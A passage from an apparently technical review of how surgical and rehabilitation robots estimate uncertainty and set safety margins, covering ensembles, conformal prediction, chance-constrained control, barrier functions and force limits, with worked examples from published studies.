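In the second patient, the standard deviation is 2.4 mm, which gives the robot good reason to stop. In the third, an artery lies above the vein. All three models were trained on images where the top dark circle was the vein, so they all measure the depth of the artery instead. Their estimates vary less than they did for the familiar patient, so the robot would not stop, and the needle would go into the wrong vessel. Ten more models trained on the same images would probably make the same mistake.

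Each model can also predict its own noise variance. The average of these variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. V estimates the epistemic uncertainty but misses any error that the models share.

An ensemble of M models takes M times the training, memory and calculation of one model, but it usually gives better warnings than dropout. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) found ensembles better calibrated than dropout alone. Accuracy dropped markedly on images from a second dataset, but higher uncertainty was still associated with lower accuracy. *MEGAN* (2025), on grading disease in endoscopy videos, also found that dropout improved calibration and ensembles improved it further. Its own method combines several models that each estimate their uncertainty. With this method, most wrong grades had higher uncertainty than correct ones, but the pattern was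 reversed for one of the four grades, which shows that an average can mislead.

Robots already use ensembles to choose actions. The system in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) takes the tissue's current shape, the desired shape and the grasping point, and produces a movement with an uncertainty estimate. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble to decide when a suturing robot should return control to the surgeon. *Agreement Volatility* (Thompson, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) got better results from a measure of how the models' agreement changes than from raw variance, so raw variance may not be the best signal.

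An alarm threshold can be easy to choose when developers have examples of what should trigger it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a non-clinical robot whose planning software sometimes proposed impossible actions, such as picking up a table. The robot's networks wrongly gave some of these actions a high value, but the ensemble variance was about ten times larger than for familiar actions, so a threshold separated the two groups. The developers could list impossible actions in advance, but nobody can list every unusual artery that a clinical robot might encounter.

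### Comparing a new input with the training data

Instead of asking several models for an answer, a detector can measure how far an input lies from the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the new input, μ is the average of the training inputs, and the matrix Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose that hip and knee speeds, each scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.9. If both joints move at +2, d is about 2.1. If the hip moves at +2 and the knee at −2, d is 8.9, because the combination is rare even though neither speed is. The calculation takes a tiny fraction of the time of a second network.

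Akbari (2023), in *Motion Planning of Robotic Systems in Diagnostic and Therapy Applications*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, built this distance into the control of a leg exoskeleton. The exoskeleton treats extra torque from the user as a request for faster and longer steps. To work out how much of the measured torque is extra, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicts the torque that a passive user would produce, from the position, speed and acceleration of six joints. If the movement is unlike the training data, that prediction may be wrong, and the exoskeleton might speed up when the user is in fact resisting it. The controller therefore multiplies the effect of the user's effort by

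w = K × |1 − d/C|

and sets w to zero when |1 − d/C| is 1 or more. C is a constant between 60 and 80, found by trial. K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of the forest's predictions differs from that of the true torques in the training data.

The formula has weaknesses as printed. The weight falls to zero as d approaches C but rises again beyond it, so a movement at a distance of 1.5C gets the same weight as one at 0.5C. K is also larger when the forest fits its training data worse, so the user's effort has more influence when the prediction is less trustworthy.

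One non-disabled person, who had also supplied the training data, tested the exoskeleton. In two trials, the tester deliberately resisted it. The distance jumped each time, and the controller held back the increase in pace and step length it would otherwise have made. Akbari set the alarm thresholds by hand while walking in the device, and the thesis gives no rate of false alarms or missed failures. The trials show that the calculation can run inside a control loop at 20 updates a second, but not how often it would be right with a patient.

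An input's distance from the training data is also different from the network's error on it. A new brand of endoscope can change the colours in every image without affecting the network's answers, and the detector would then raise repeated false alarms. An adversarial attack alters an image slightly, in a way chosen to make the network fail, so the image may stay close to the training data. In *GUARDIAN*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2025) studied such attacks on models that recognise surgical actions in video but do not control a robot. They combined training on altered images, cleaning of the input and an estimate of uncertainty, and raised the score for identifying the instrument, the action and its target together from 8% to 23.58%, which is still low. This score measures recognition, which can improve without the model's confidence becoming a better guide to its errors.

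### An exoskeleton that switches itself off

*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (Tourk, Galoaa et al., 2025) compared several of these methods on people and then tested the best one outdoors. The ankle exoskeleton was trained on data from nine people walking and jogging on a treadmill. It should switch off during any other movement, because a push at the wrong moment could trip the wearer.

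Seven networks estimated how far each leg had progressed through its stride. The software calculated the variance among their estimates for each leg, averaged the two variances, smoothed the result over half a second, and switched the motors off when it exceeded a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold that 99.5% of the training data fell below, so others could use the method without examples of unfamiliar movements.

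Each method's score was Youden's J, the percentage of familiar movement correctly accepted plus the percentage of unfamiliar movement correctly rejected, minus 100. A perfect detector scores 100 and random guessing scores 0. On recordings from three new people, the ensemble scored 92.3, and its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points.

The alternatives did much worse. Rebuilding errors from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, were a poor guide to unfamiliar movements because many of the unfamiliar activities involved standing or sitting still, and a signal that hardly changes is easy to rebuild. The researchers instead measured how isolated each compressed signal was from those of the training data, and this scored 58.5. A network trained to distinguish real walking data from artificial copies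 scored only 63.0, partly because it wrongly rejected jogging, which was in its training data.

The threshold mattered as much as the method. A second ensemble, trained to predict a made-up quantity calculated from the sensor signals, scored 70.9 with a threshold set from the training data, but would have scored 89.5 with one chosen afterwards to suit the test data.

Three other people then wore the exoskeleton on an outdoor course with ramps, kerbs, benches and stairs, and the first ensemble's score fell to 74.4. Accuracy was above 85% for every group of activities except the stairs, where it was 71.1%. The stairs had an unusually gentle slope, with steps 15 cm high and 41 cm deep, and the seven networks often gave similar stride estimates, as if the wearer were on a ramp. On a staircase of ordinary steepness, accuracy was 88.9%. Accuracy fell to 65.5% within half a second of a change of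 activity. The networks' input covers the last second of movement, so just after the wearer stops walking, most of it still shows walking. The smoothing adds a delay of another quarter of a second, about half a step at an ordinary pace.

The three people could all jog and skip, but someone relearning to walk after a stroke might move so differently from the training group that the exoskeleton would reject their ordinary walking and give no assistance, even though they need more help.

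### Conformal prediction

The methods above produce a score, and someone still has to decide how large a score is too large. Conformal prediction sets such a limit from past errors, and it works with any model:

1. Choose the share of misses to accept, α. For 95% coverage, α = 0.05.
2. Run the finished model on n cases that played no part in its training, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
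4. For a new case, extend the range by that error on either side of the prediction.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 3.1 mm and the model predicts a vein depth of 12 mm, the range is 8.9 to 15.1 mm.

If the new case resembles the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 95. This holds even if the errors don't follow a normal distribution or the model is poor, though a poor model gives a wide range. With too few past cases, the method cannot give a finite range. For example, with 18 errors and α = 0.05, step 3 requires the 19th error, which doesn't exist. The 99.99% coverage that Thumm and colleagues chose for a person's joints requires at least 9,999 past errors.

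Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, applied the method to video of pituitary surgery. Their network uses 64 frames to predict the direction and distance that an instrument will move over the next eight. The predicted range of directions contained the true direction 69.8% of the time, against a target of 70%, but the range was 112° wide, nearly a third of a circle.

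A robot needs both the direction and the distance to be right, but both fell within their predicted ranges in only 43.8% of cases. Two ranges that each miss 30% of the time can together miss up to 60%. Setting each to miss only 15% of the time raised joint coverage to 67.8%, but it widened the direction range to 212°. That is more than half the circle, which gives a surgeon or a robot little guidance even if the coverage is accurate. For direction alone, letting the width vary from case to case did slightly better than a fixed width, with a range of 104°.

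### What the guarantee leaves out

The 95% is an average over similar cases and is not guaranteed for each patient. Coverage can be poor for a minority even when the average is 95%, just as the 90% confidence was well calibrated overall although errors were frequent in patients with scarred veins. The average is also taken over the different sets of past cases that the developers could have collected. With 99 independent errors in each set and a target of 95%, the coverage of the resulting bound varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

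Pham and colleagues measured how much performance can vary within such an average. They degraded surgical video in six ways, including blur, noise and changes of brightness, at five levels of severity. They set one alarm threshold so that their monitor would miss 10% of the failed outlines overall, and compared it with a separate threshold for each severity level.

| Severity | Failures missed, one threshold | Failures missed, separate thresholds |
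|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 9.9% |

With one threshold, the monitor missed half the failures in the mildly degraded video, which a surgeon would be least likely to distrust. Using a separate threshold for each level of severity corrected this, but false alarms on mildly degraded frames rose from 12.8% to 58.7%. The researchers also knew the severity because they had added the blur and noise themselves, but in an operating theatre the software would have to estimate it.

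The guarantee can fail completely at a new hospital, because its patients and scanners may differ from those that produced the past errors. The model may still rank doubtful cases below clear ones even though its probabilities are no longer accurate. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates can deteriorate in the same way.

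Video creates another difficulty because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and thousands of frames from one operation still describe only one patient. Sangalli and colleagues used data from six patients to set their ranges and from four to test them. They argue that random sampling makes the cases comparable, but when they reshuffled the data, coverage for the distance moved had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at the 70% target. A peer reviewer of their paper also objected that lighting and the instruments' appearance change during an operation, which can last for hours. Pham and colleagues say that because frames depend on one another, they can report measured coverage but not a certified guarantee.

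### Versions that adapt

Statisticians have proposed many fixes. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) cites versions of conformal prediction for time series, populations that shift in unknown ways, and planning a robot's motion among moving agents.

One approach gives past errors different weights. Suppose scarred livers make up 5% of the old hospital's cases and 30% of the new one's. Each error from a scarred liver gets a weight of 6, and each of the others gets about 0.74. Of 99 past errors, only about five would come from scarred livers, yet they would carry 30% of the weight, so the bound would depend heavily on them. The weights correct only for the change in the mix of patients. If the new hospital's scanner makes the model less accurate on the same livers, the old errors will be too small no matter how they are weighted.

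Another version adjusts α after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

where mₜ is 1 if the last range missed and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095, which widens the next range, and it takes 19 successes to undo that. The long-run share of misses approaches 5% however the data change, but it can take a while. After 1,000 predictions, the mathematics guarantees only that the share is below about 15%, and after 10,000, below about 6%. The misses can also come in a cluster, for instance all during one coughing fit. After enough of them, αₜ falls below zero and the range becomes infinite. That preserves the guarantee but gives the robot no location to aim at.

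The rule also needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A camera that follows the skin can supply it many times a second. If the CyberKnife checks a tumour by X-ray every 30 seconds, collecting 1,000 answers would take more than eight hours. A robot that chooses which tube to cut may get the answer only after the cut.

### Disagreement and danger

Even a well-calibrated estimate of uncertainty about an action is different from the probability of harm. Suppose three models propose grasping a gallbladder 5, 20 and 35 mm along its edge. The standard deviation of these positions is 12 mm, but all three are safe. For the three models that mistook an artery for a vein, the standard deviation was 0.08 mm. A robot that stops whenever the standard deviation exceeds 1 mm would interrupt the safe grasp and continue with the dangerous puncture.

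Averaging the predictions of several models can produce an unsafe path even when each model's path is safe. If one path passes 10 mm to the left of a vessel and another passes 10 mm to the right, their average goes through the vessel.

Tourk and colleagues make a similar distinction for their exoskeleton. A push on shallow stairs is a detection error, but it may still help because the movement resembles walking up a ramp. A push is more dangerous when the wearer's feet are off the ground, and the ensemble did well in that situation.

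To estimate the probability of harm, designers have to list the conditions the patient might be in and combine the probability of each with the damage that the action would do:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(condition) × P(harm | action, condition)

If an artery lies where the models predict the vein in 1 patient in 100, and the robot cannot tell the two apart, it will puncture an artery in about 1% of patients, however closely the models agree. This rate has to come from anatomical studies or records of outcomes because it cannot be estimated from the ensemble's variance. Records of rare injuries build up slowly, and even after 300 procedures without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (a one-sided 95% bound).

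## Planning and control with a safety margin

To pass near a blood vessel, a robot needs a rule for how far to stay from it. Software can calculate that distance from the size of the position error and from how often the team would accept contact. Suppose the position of a needle tip relative to the vessel wall has an error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, and the team allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of touching the wall. This is a chance constraint, a requirement that the probability of breaking a limit stay below a stated value:

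P(e ≥ m) ≤ δ

Here, e is the error toward the vessel, m is the margin, and δ is 0.001. The margin could be 1.55 mm or 15.8 mm, depending on what the designer assumes about rare, large errors.

### Three margins from one standard deviation

If the errors follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, the designer needs the number of standard deviations that only one error in 1,000 exceeds in that direction. The number is 3.09, so

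m = 3.09 × 0.5 = 1.55 mm

Errors from image processing rarely follow a Gaussian curve exactly. A weaker assumption is that they are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors become rare at least as fast as under some Gaussian. For an error e, the average of exp(se) must be at most exp(σ²s²/2) for every number s, where σ² is called the variance proxy. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives as examples Gaussian errors, uniform errors and any error that averages zero and stays within fixed limits.

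Ao, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise*, derive the margin from this definition. For any positive s, the error reaches m exactly when exp(se) reaches exp(sm). A positive quantity reaches a threshold with a probability of at most its average divided by the threshold, so

P(e ≥ m) ≤ exp(σ²s²/2 − sm)

The right-hand side is smallest when s = m/σ², where it equals exp(−m²/(2σ²)). Setting this equal to δ gives

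m = σ√(2 ln(1/δ)) = 0.5 × 3.72 = 1.86 mm

A designer may trust nothing except the mean and the variance. For any positive number c, an error of at least m makes (e + c)² at least (m + c)², so the same argument gives P(e ≥ m) ≤ (σ² + c²)/(m + c)². The best choice is c = σ²/m, which turns the bound into σ²/(σ² + m²). Setting this equal to δ gives

m = σ√((1 − δ)/δ) = 0.5 × 31.6 = 15.8 mm

The last margin is necessary for some errors, even though it looks absurd. For example, software might place the vessel within 0.02 mm in 999 cases out of 1,000, and in the remaining case mistake a structure 15.8 mm away for the vessel. Its errors can average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, yet any smaller margin would fail in that one case. The two smaller margins are safe only if such mistakes do not happen.

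That error has a fixed maximum, so it is sub-Gaussian too, but its variance proxy is about 18 mm² instead of 0.25 mm². With σ = 4.25 mm, the sub-Gaussian formula also gives a margin of 15.8 mm. Designers therefore have to estimate the variance proxy rather than put an ordinary standard deviation into the formula. Ao, Köhler and colleagues estimated it from 5,000 samples. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 cases would appear about five times in 5,000 samples, but would be absent from nine in ten sets of 100 samples.

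The allowed chance of 1 in 1,000 covers only a single step of the motion. If the needle takes 100 steps to pass the vessel, the chance of touching it at some point could be as high as 10%. To keep the chance for the whole passage no higher than 1 in 1,000, the designer can allow a chance of 1 in 100,000 at each step.

| Assumption about the errors | Margin at 1 in 1,000 | Margin at 1 in 100,000 |
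|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.55 mm | 2.13 mm |
| Sub-Gaussian, same σ | 1.86 mm | 2.40 mm |
| Mean and variance only | 15.8 mm | 158 mm |

All these margins assume that the errors average zero. If an undetected bias shifts the needle 1 mm toward the vessel, the Gaussian margin leaves only 0.55 mm for the noise, and the chance of contact rises from 0.1% to about 14%.

### Planning several steps ahead

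Predictive control uses such margins to choose a movement. At each step, software predicts the positions that different short sequences of movements would produce. Among the sequences that stay within the limits, it picks the one with the lowest score, usually a weighted sum of the squared distance from the goal and the squared size of the movements. It carries out only the first movement, then measures again and makes a new plan.

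Errors add up along the plan, so a margin that suits the next step may be too small for the tenth. Suppose each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm that never exceeds 0.3 mm. Robust predictive control plans for the worst case, so it must allow for ten errors of 0.3 mm in the same direction, or 3 mm. Chance-constrained control relies on the errors partly cancelling out. After ten steps their standard deviation is 0.1 × √10, or 0.32 mm, and a Gaussian margin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded is 0.98 mm. Feedback reduces both margins. If the robot measures its position exactly and corrects half of its error at every step, the worst-case margin stays within 0.6 mm and the chance-constrained margin within 0.36 mm. The advantage of the worst-case margin is that it still holds if all the errors are in the same direction.

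Ao, Köhler and colleagues compared these approaches in three simulated tasks: moving a weight on a spring, landing a rocket, and steering a spinal drill by ultrasound. Each method predicted a region that should contain the true position at least 95% of the time. The sub-Gaussian regions contained it at least 98.6% of the time in every task. The Gaussian regions contained it only 63.6% of the time at one point in the rocket landing, where the noise grew sevenfold near the ground and a single averaged variance no longer described it. Worst-case control found no permitted plan in any task, because its regions were too large.

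In the drilling task, however, the choice of margin hardly mattered. Over 100 runs, the sub-Gaussian controller broke a limit in 1% of runs at the worst moment, the Gaussian one in 4%, and the one that used only the mean and variance in none. All were within the 5% allowed, and their costs differed by less than 0.01%. A larger margin raised the cost substantially only when the goal lay close to a limit. On the spring, the controller that used only the mean and variance had a cost of 6.34, against 3.84 for the sub-Gaussian one. The Gaussian controller had the lowest cost, 3.10, but broke the limit in 10% of runs at the worst moment.

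### A spinal drill with a biased position estimate

Errors in matching an ultrasound image to a scan may not average to zero. *Robust-Sub-Gaussian Model Predictive Control for Safe Ultrasound-Image-Guided Robotic Spinal Surgery* (Ao, Prajapat and colleagues, 2025) extends the sub-Gaussian method to such biased errors. The task was to drill a screw hole through the pedicle, a narrow bridge of vertebral bone close to nerves.

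One simulated robot arm held a 3D ultrasound probe and another held a 4 mm drill. A neural network outlined the bone surface in the ultrasound images, and software matched this outline to a CT scan to find the drill's position relative to the planned hole.

Like Bogatyrenko and colleagues' method for the beating heart, the controller allowed for the worst bias within known limits and added a likely range for the noise, which it treated as sub-Gaussian. In one dimension, with a bias of up to 1 mm and a noise σ of 0.5 mm, a margin of 2.86 mm (1 mm for bias plus 1.86 mm for noise) would keep the chance of a larger error in a given direction to at most 1 in 1,000. The controller also allowed for the worst effects of breathing and of errors in the arm's movement.

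The safe region was a funnel, wide outside the body and narrow inside the bone, with a stop at the planned depth. The researchers set δ to 0.01 at each step and ran 100 tests with breathing movements and drilling forces based on recordings from pigs. "Coverage" in this table is the lowest share of runs, at any moment, in which the predicted region contained the drill. With δ at 0.01, it should have been at least 99%.

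| Controller | No breach of the side wall | Breach under 2 mm | Drilled too deep, through the bone | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and sub-Gaussian noise | 33.5% | 66.5% | 0% | 100% |
| The same, with slower ultrasound | 29.0% | 71.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Sub-Gaussian noise, no bias | 34.0% | 66.0% | 0.11% | 84% |
| Gaussian noise, no bias | 34.3% | 65.7% | 4.39% | 23% |
| Ordinary position control | 8.9% | 78.9% | 6.47% | – |

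Worst-case control again found no plan that reached the target. All the predictive controllers in the table kept side breaches below the accepted limit of 2 mm, while ordinary position control exceeded it in about 12% of cases. The reported fractions are too precise to be shares of 100 runs, so they probably count moments within the runs. Allowing for bias made its clearest difference in depth, where it kept the drill from going through the bone.

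Because of the extra margin, the drill stopped short of the full depth, and the final hole overlapped the planned one by 73.2%, compared with 76.4% for the Gaussian controller. The overlap was 71.6% when ultrasound images arrived only 3.3 times a second, a rate that existing 3D probes can reach.

Ao and colleagues estimated the limits on the bias and noise from 100 runs in the same simulator they used for the tests. The results therefore show that the calculation works when the limits are right, but not that the limits would be right for a patient. The simulated patient was rigid, so its tissues did not shift against one another. If a real scanner assumed the wrong speed of sound and the simulator did not include that error, the real bias could exceed the limit. Coverage was 100% when 99% would have been enough, which suggests that the margin was larger than the simulated errors required.

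### The barrier as a speed limit

A control barrier function checks the robot's current command without planning a sequence of movements. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a needle approaching a vessel, h can be the remaining distance d, and the rule is

v ≤ αd

where v is the speed of approach and α is a constant. With α = 2 per second, the needle may approach at 20 mm per second from 10 mm away, but only at 2 mm per second from 1 mm away. A needle that always moves at the limit follows d(t) = d₀ exp(−αt), so it keeps getting closer to the vessel but never reaches it. Software leaves slower commands unchanged and reduces faster ones to the limit. It only has to change the part of the movement directed at the vessel, so the needle can still slide past.

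This assumes that the distance is exact. If the measured distance d̂ may be too large by as much as ε, the rule becomes

v ≤ α(d̂ − ε)

Setting ε to the 1.86 mm margin lowers the speed limit at a reading of 5 mm from 10 to 6.3 mm per second, and the approach stops when the reading reaches 1.86 mm. A margin taken from a chance constraint gives only a probability of safety at each reading. If ε is a true upper limit on the error, the needle cannot touch the vessel as long as the vessel stays still and the robot obeys the speed limit.

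If the vessel wall is moving toward the needle, the software must also subtract the wall's speed from the needle's speed limit. In the example, a wall approaching at 12 mm per second lowers the limit from 6.3 to −5.7 mm per second, so the needle must retreat.

The robot also has to respond quickly enough. Liang and colleagues' humanoid robot took about 156 milliseconds to follow the surgeon's hand. With the same delay and α = 10 per second, a needle moving at the limit would cover 1.56 times the remaining distance before the robot slowed down. With α = 2 per second, it would cover about a third of that distance. A lower α allows more delay but makes every approach slower.

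### Limiting force when the surface is misplaced

An ultrasound robot has to touch the patient, so its barrier must limit force instead of distance. *Safe contact-based robot active search using Bayesian optimization and control barrier functions* (Vinter-Hviid, Sloth and colleagues, 2024) describes such a barrier for a robot that scans finger joints for rheumatoid arthritis. Too much pressure can hurt an inflamed joint and block the blood flow that the scan is meant to show. The force limit is 5 N, so the barrier function is h = 5 − f, where f is the contact force in newtons.

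Their model treats the hand as a spring and a damper:

f = k(z − z₀) + bż

Here z is the position of the probe, ż is its speed, z₀ is the position of the skin, k is the stiffness and b is the damping. The force depends on z₀, which the robot may not know accurately, but the force's rate of change does not, as long as the hand stays still. The barrier therefore takes the current force from the torque sensors in the robot's joints and uses the model only to predict how the next movement will change that force.

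The researchers tested this on a model hand. The estimated stiffness was 1,285, or about 1.3 N per millimetre if the unit is newtons per metre. Misplacing the surface by 4 mm would then cause a force error of about 5 N, which is the whole allowance. The probe started at positions from 1 mm inside the surface to 4 mm above it. With an ordinary force controller, the force exceeded 5 N by an amount that depended on the starting position, but with the barrier it stayed below 5 N every time.

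Vinter-Hviid and colleagues say that the barrier is not robust to hand movement, such as a patient lifting their hand during the scan. At that stiffness, a hand rising at 20 mm per second would increase the force by about 26 N per second and use up the 5 N allowance in a fifth of a second. The robot would measure the rising force and might withdraw in time, but the mathematics no longer guarantees it. The experiment is good evidence that the barrier can handle a misplaced surface, but it did not test a moving one.

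### A margin that follows the uncertainty

A fixed margin has to suit the worst conditions a robot will meet. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC*, instead let the margin vary for a robot that moves a laparoscope, the camera in keyhole surgery. The camera has to keep the instruments in view without moving so often that it disturbs the surgeon. The safe region is a circle in the image, and

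h = (r − βσ)² − ‖s − c‖²

where r is the radius of the circle, c is its centre, s is the predicted position of the instrument in the image, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction and β sets how strongly the uncertainty shrinks the circle. With r = 200 pixels and β = 2, an uncertainty of 10 pixels reduces the permitted radius to 180.

A Gaussian process learns from earlier movements how far friction, stretching cables or errors in the arm's assumed dimensions shift the image from where a simple model of the arm predicts it will be. The controller adds the average shift to its prediction and uses the variance, a measure of uncertainty, to set the safety margin. It plans ten steps ahead, and the barrier limits the instrument to using up at most half of the remaining h at each step.

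The controller also applies a Gaussian chance constraint, ‖s − c‖ + κσ ≤ r, where κ is the number of standard deviations for the required probability (2.33 for 99%). This treats the edge of the circle as a straight line, which works well when the uncertainty is small compared with the circle. If 2.33σ equalled the radius, an instrument at the centre would have a 6.7% chance of being outside the circle instead of the intended 1%.

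In simulation, Wang and colleagues introduced a 10% error in the arm's dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Without a visibility limit, the camera kept the instrument in view 61.73% of the time. A fixed limit raised this to 98.97%, and the full method raised it to 99.98%. The full method also reduced the average tracking error by 77% compared with the fixed limit.

They then used a commercial surgical robot, MicroPort's Toumai, to follow two instruments as they moved between three small spheres sewn onto a surgical drape. For the first movement, they compared the method with a controller that constantly centred the target. Both kept the target in view more than 99.9% of the time, but the full method moved the camera only about one-twentieth as much, because it left the camera still until the target approached the edge of the circle. Over the complete sequence, the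 full method kept the target in view 99.92% of the time, which is equivalent to losing sight of it for about 3 seconds in an hour.

These results don't show how much the variable margin contributed. In the simulation, the full method introduced the learned correction and the variable margin at the same time, and the correction alone may account for much of the smaller tracking error. The test on the real robot did not include the fixed limit. The paper's table of settings also leaves out β and the required probability, so readers cannot compare the time in view with the intended guarantee.

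### A barrier in the wrong place

A barrier set from a wrong position protects the wrong place, as with the orthopaedic robot's boundary. If registration puts a vessel wall 3 mm farther from the robot than it is, and the margin is 1.86 mm, the robot may move 1.14 mm past the real wall while h stays positive. The margin has to include the registration error, and someone has to check that the boundary encloses the right structure.

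Empleo and colleagues' suturing system combines a barrier with an ensemble of four models that learned to insert a needle from about 100 simulated demonstrations. Software compares the models' disagreement with the level measured in familiar conditions to determine when to return control to the surgeon. Once a stitch has begun, the barrier keeps the needle tip inside an ellipsoid around the wound so that the robot cannot pull the needle through the tissue and tear it. The tip's speed towards the edge may not exceed αh, where h is 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge.

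The researchers tested the ensemble by disturbing the simulation, and let the robot continue after each warning to see what it did.

| Disturbance | Runs | What the ensemble detected |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 12 | Dropped at step 8, detected at step 30 |
| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Detected throughout |
| Suture pad moved before insertion | 9 | Disagreement did not always rise |
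| Pad moved after insertion | 27 | Detected around step 70 |

The third result is not necessarily a failure, because the training data included many pad positions and the robot could often adjust. The dropped needle is more worrying, because the robot continued for 22 steps without it before the warning. The barrier would not have helped, since it limits the tip's movement but cannot check whether the gripper is still holding a needle.

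The researchers did not run the barrier live because the simulator could correct the robot's speed at most once a second, compared with at least 100 times a second for the real research robot. Instead, they recorded a needle path and applied the barrier to it afterwards. The original path left the ellipsoid, but the corrected path stayed inside. This confirms that the formula works as intended when the position is known and the robot is responsive. It does not show how the two safeguards work together, or how the barrier would perform with the stretching cables of a real surgical arm.

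The ellipsoid was also set by hand, and the ensemble's uncertainty did not change its size. If the tissue moved 10 mm after insertion and the ellipsoid did not follow, the barrier would hold the needle near the wound's old position and could cause a tear. Empleo and colleagues suggest that a surgeon could draw the region on a screen, or a team could define it before the operation and use software to align it with the live image. The second option would bring registration error back into the margin.

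### When no permitted movement is left

A margin that is too large can make a procedure impossible. Suppose a needle 1 mm wide has to pass between two vessels 4.5 mm apart, with a margin on each side. With the Gaussian margin, the needle needs a gap of 4.1 mm and can pass. It needs 4.7 mm with the sub-Gaussian margin and nearly 33 mm with the margin based only on mean and variance, so in both cases the software finds no permitted path.

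The same thing happened to the worst-case controllers in the drilling simulations. A margin can also cause harm when it doesn't block the robot. A robot that stays 15.8 mm from every vessel while removing a tumour may leave some of the tumour behind, and a surgeon who finds a robot's behaviour too conservative may switch the safeguard off.

Ao, Prajapat and colleagues proved that if their spinal controller has a permitted plan at the start, it will have one at every later step, as long as the errors stay within the assumed bounds. This matters because running out of permitted plans halfway through a vertebra is worse than not starting. If the errors exceed those bounds, or the controller has no such proof, the software can stop the robot. It can also loosen the safety limit and add a heavy penalty for crossing it, which keeps the robot moving but gives up the guarantee.

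Designers can also reduce the caution by using barriers that estimate a disturbance and compensate for it, as Empleo and colleagues describe. The margin then only has to cover what remains. The margin can also vary with the uncertainty, but this is dangerous when the uncertainty estimate is wrong. In the earlier example, three models mistook an artery for a vein with a standard deviation of only 0.08 mm, for which the sub-Gaussian formula would give a margin of 0.3 mm. A variable margin should therefore have a minimum that covers the errors the models may share.

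Often the simplest response is to measure again before moving. For the gap between the two vessels, averaging two independent readings reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.35 mm. The sub-Gaussian margin shrinks to 1.3 mm, so the needle needs a gap of only 3.6 mm. The robot can then pass without relaxing the safety requirement, provided the vessels stay still between readings and neither reading is biased.

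A robot can also move to learn, as long as a limit protects the patient. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2023) describes methods that improve a model from data while keeping the robot in a safe set of states, so that it need not be as cautious as it would be under a controller designed for every possible error. Vinter-Hviid and colleagues' robot takes a similar approach when it searches for the best view of a joint, with the force barrier as its limit. A Gaussian process predicts image quality at positions the robot has not yet tried, and the robot chooses its next path based on the expected improvement along it. The search stops when the quality score exceeds 0.9 out of 1 with 95% confidence.

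In a live test on 14 joints, this search succeeded within 60 seconds in 92% of cases, compared with 79% for a standard search that considered only the end of each path. The difference is about two joints, which is weak evidence that this search is better. This search also assumes that the hand stays still, but the patient is more likely to move the longer the robot spends gathering information.

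## Limiting force and speed, stopping and retreating

A margin calculated from past errors can fail when a new kind of error occurs, so designers add protections that do not depend on the robot's predictions. These limit the robot's force and speed, keep it out of certain places, or stop it, even if its estimate of the patient's position is wrong.

### Weak motors, slow arms and hard stops

The simplest protection is a motor too weak to do serious harm. If a motor can turn a joint with at most 3 newton-metres, a probe 0.3 m from that joint can press steadily with no more than 10 N, whatever the software commands. But a moving arm also has momentum. If it runs into tissue that behaves like a spring, and the motor stops pushing at the moment of contact, the peak force is about

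F = v√(mk)

where v is the arm's speed, m its moving mass and k the stiffness of the tissue. Take a moving mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 1,133 N/m, which Foster, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Rate Force-Image Control with Model-Based Orientation Limits for Robotic Ultrasound*, measured on a gelatin model. At 50 mm per second the peak is 3.4 N, and at 250 mm per second it is 17 N. Halving the speed halves the peak, while halving the mass lowers it by only 29%, so a speed cap is often the cheaper protection.

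Mechanical parts can limit force without software. *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions* (Qin, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a constant-force spring for scanning pregnant women, a flexible joint between arm and probe, and a clutch that keeps the force within a safe range if the force sensor fails.

Software can keep a tool out of a forbidden region by rejecting any command that would take it past the boundary. A collar on a needle sets a similar limit mechanically, stopping the needle when it hits the needle guide. Neither protects the patient if the boundary is in the wrong place. If a robot holds the guide above the skin and the patient rises 10 mm towards it, a collar set for a depth of 60 mm lets the needle go 70 mm into the body.

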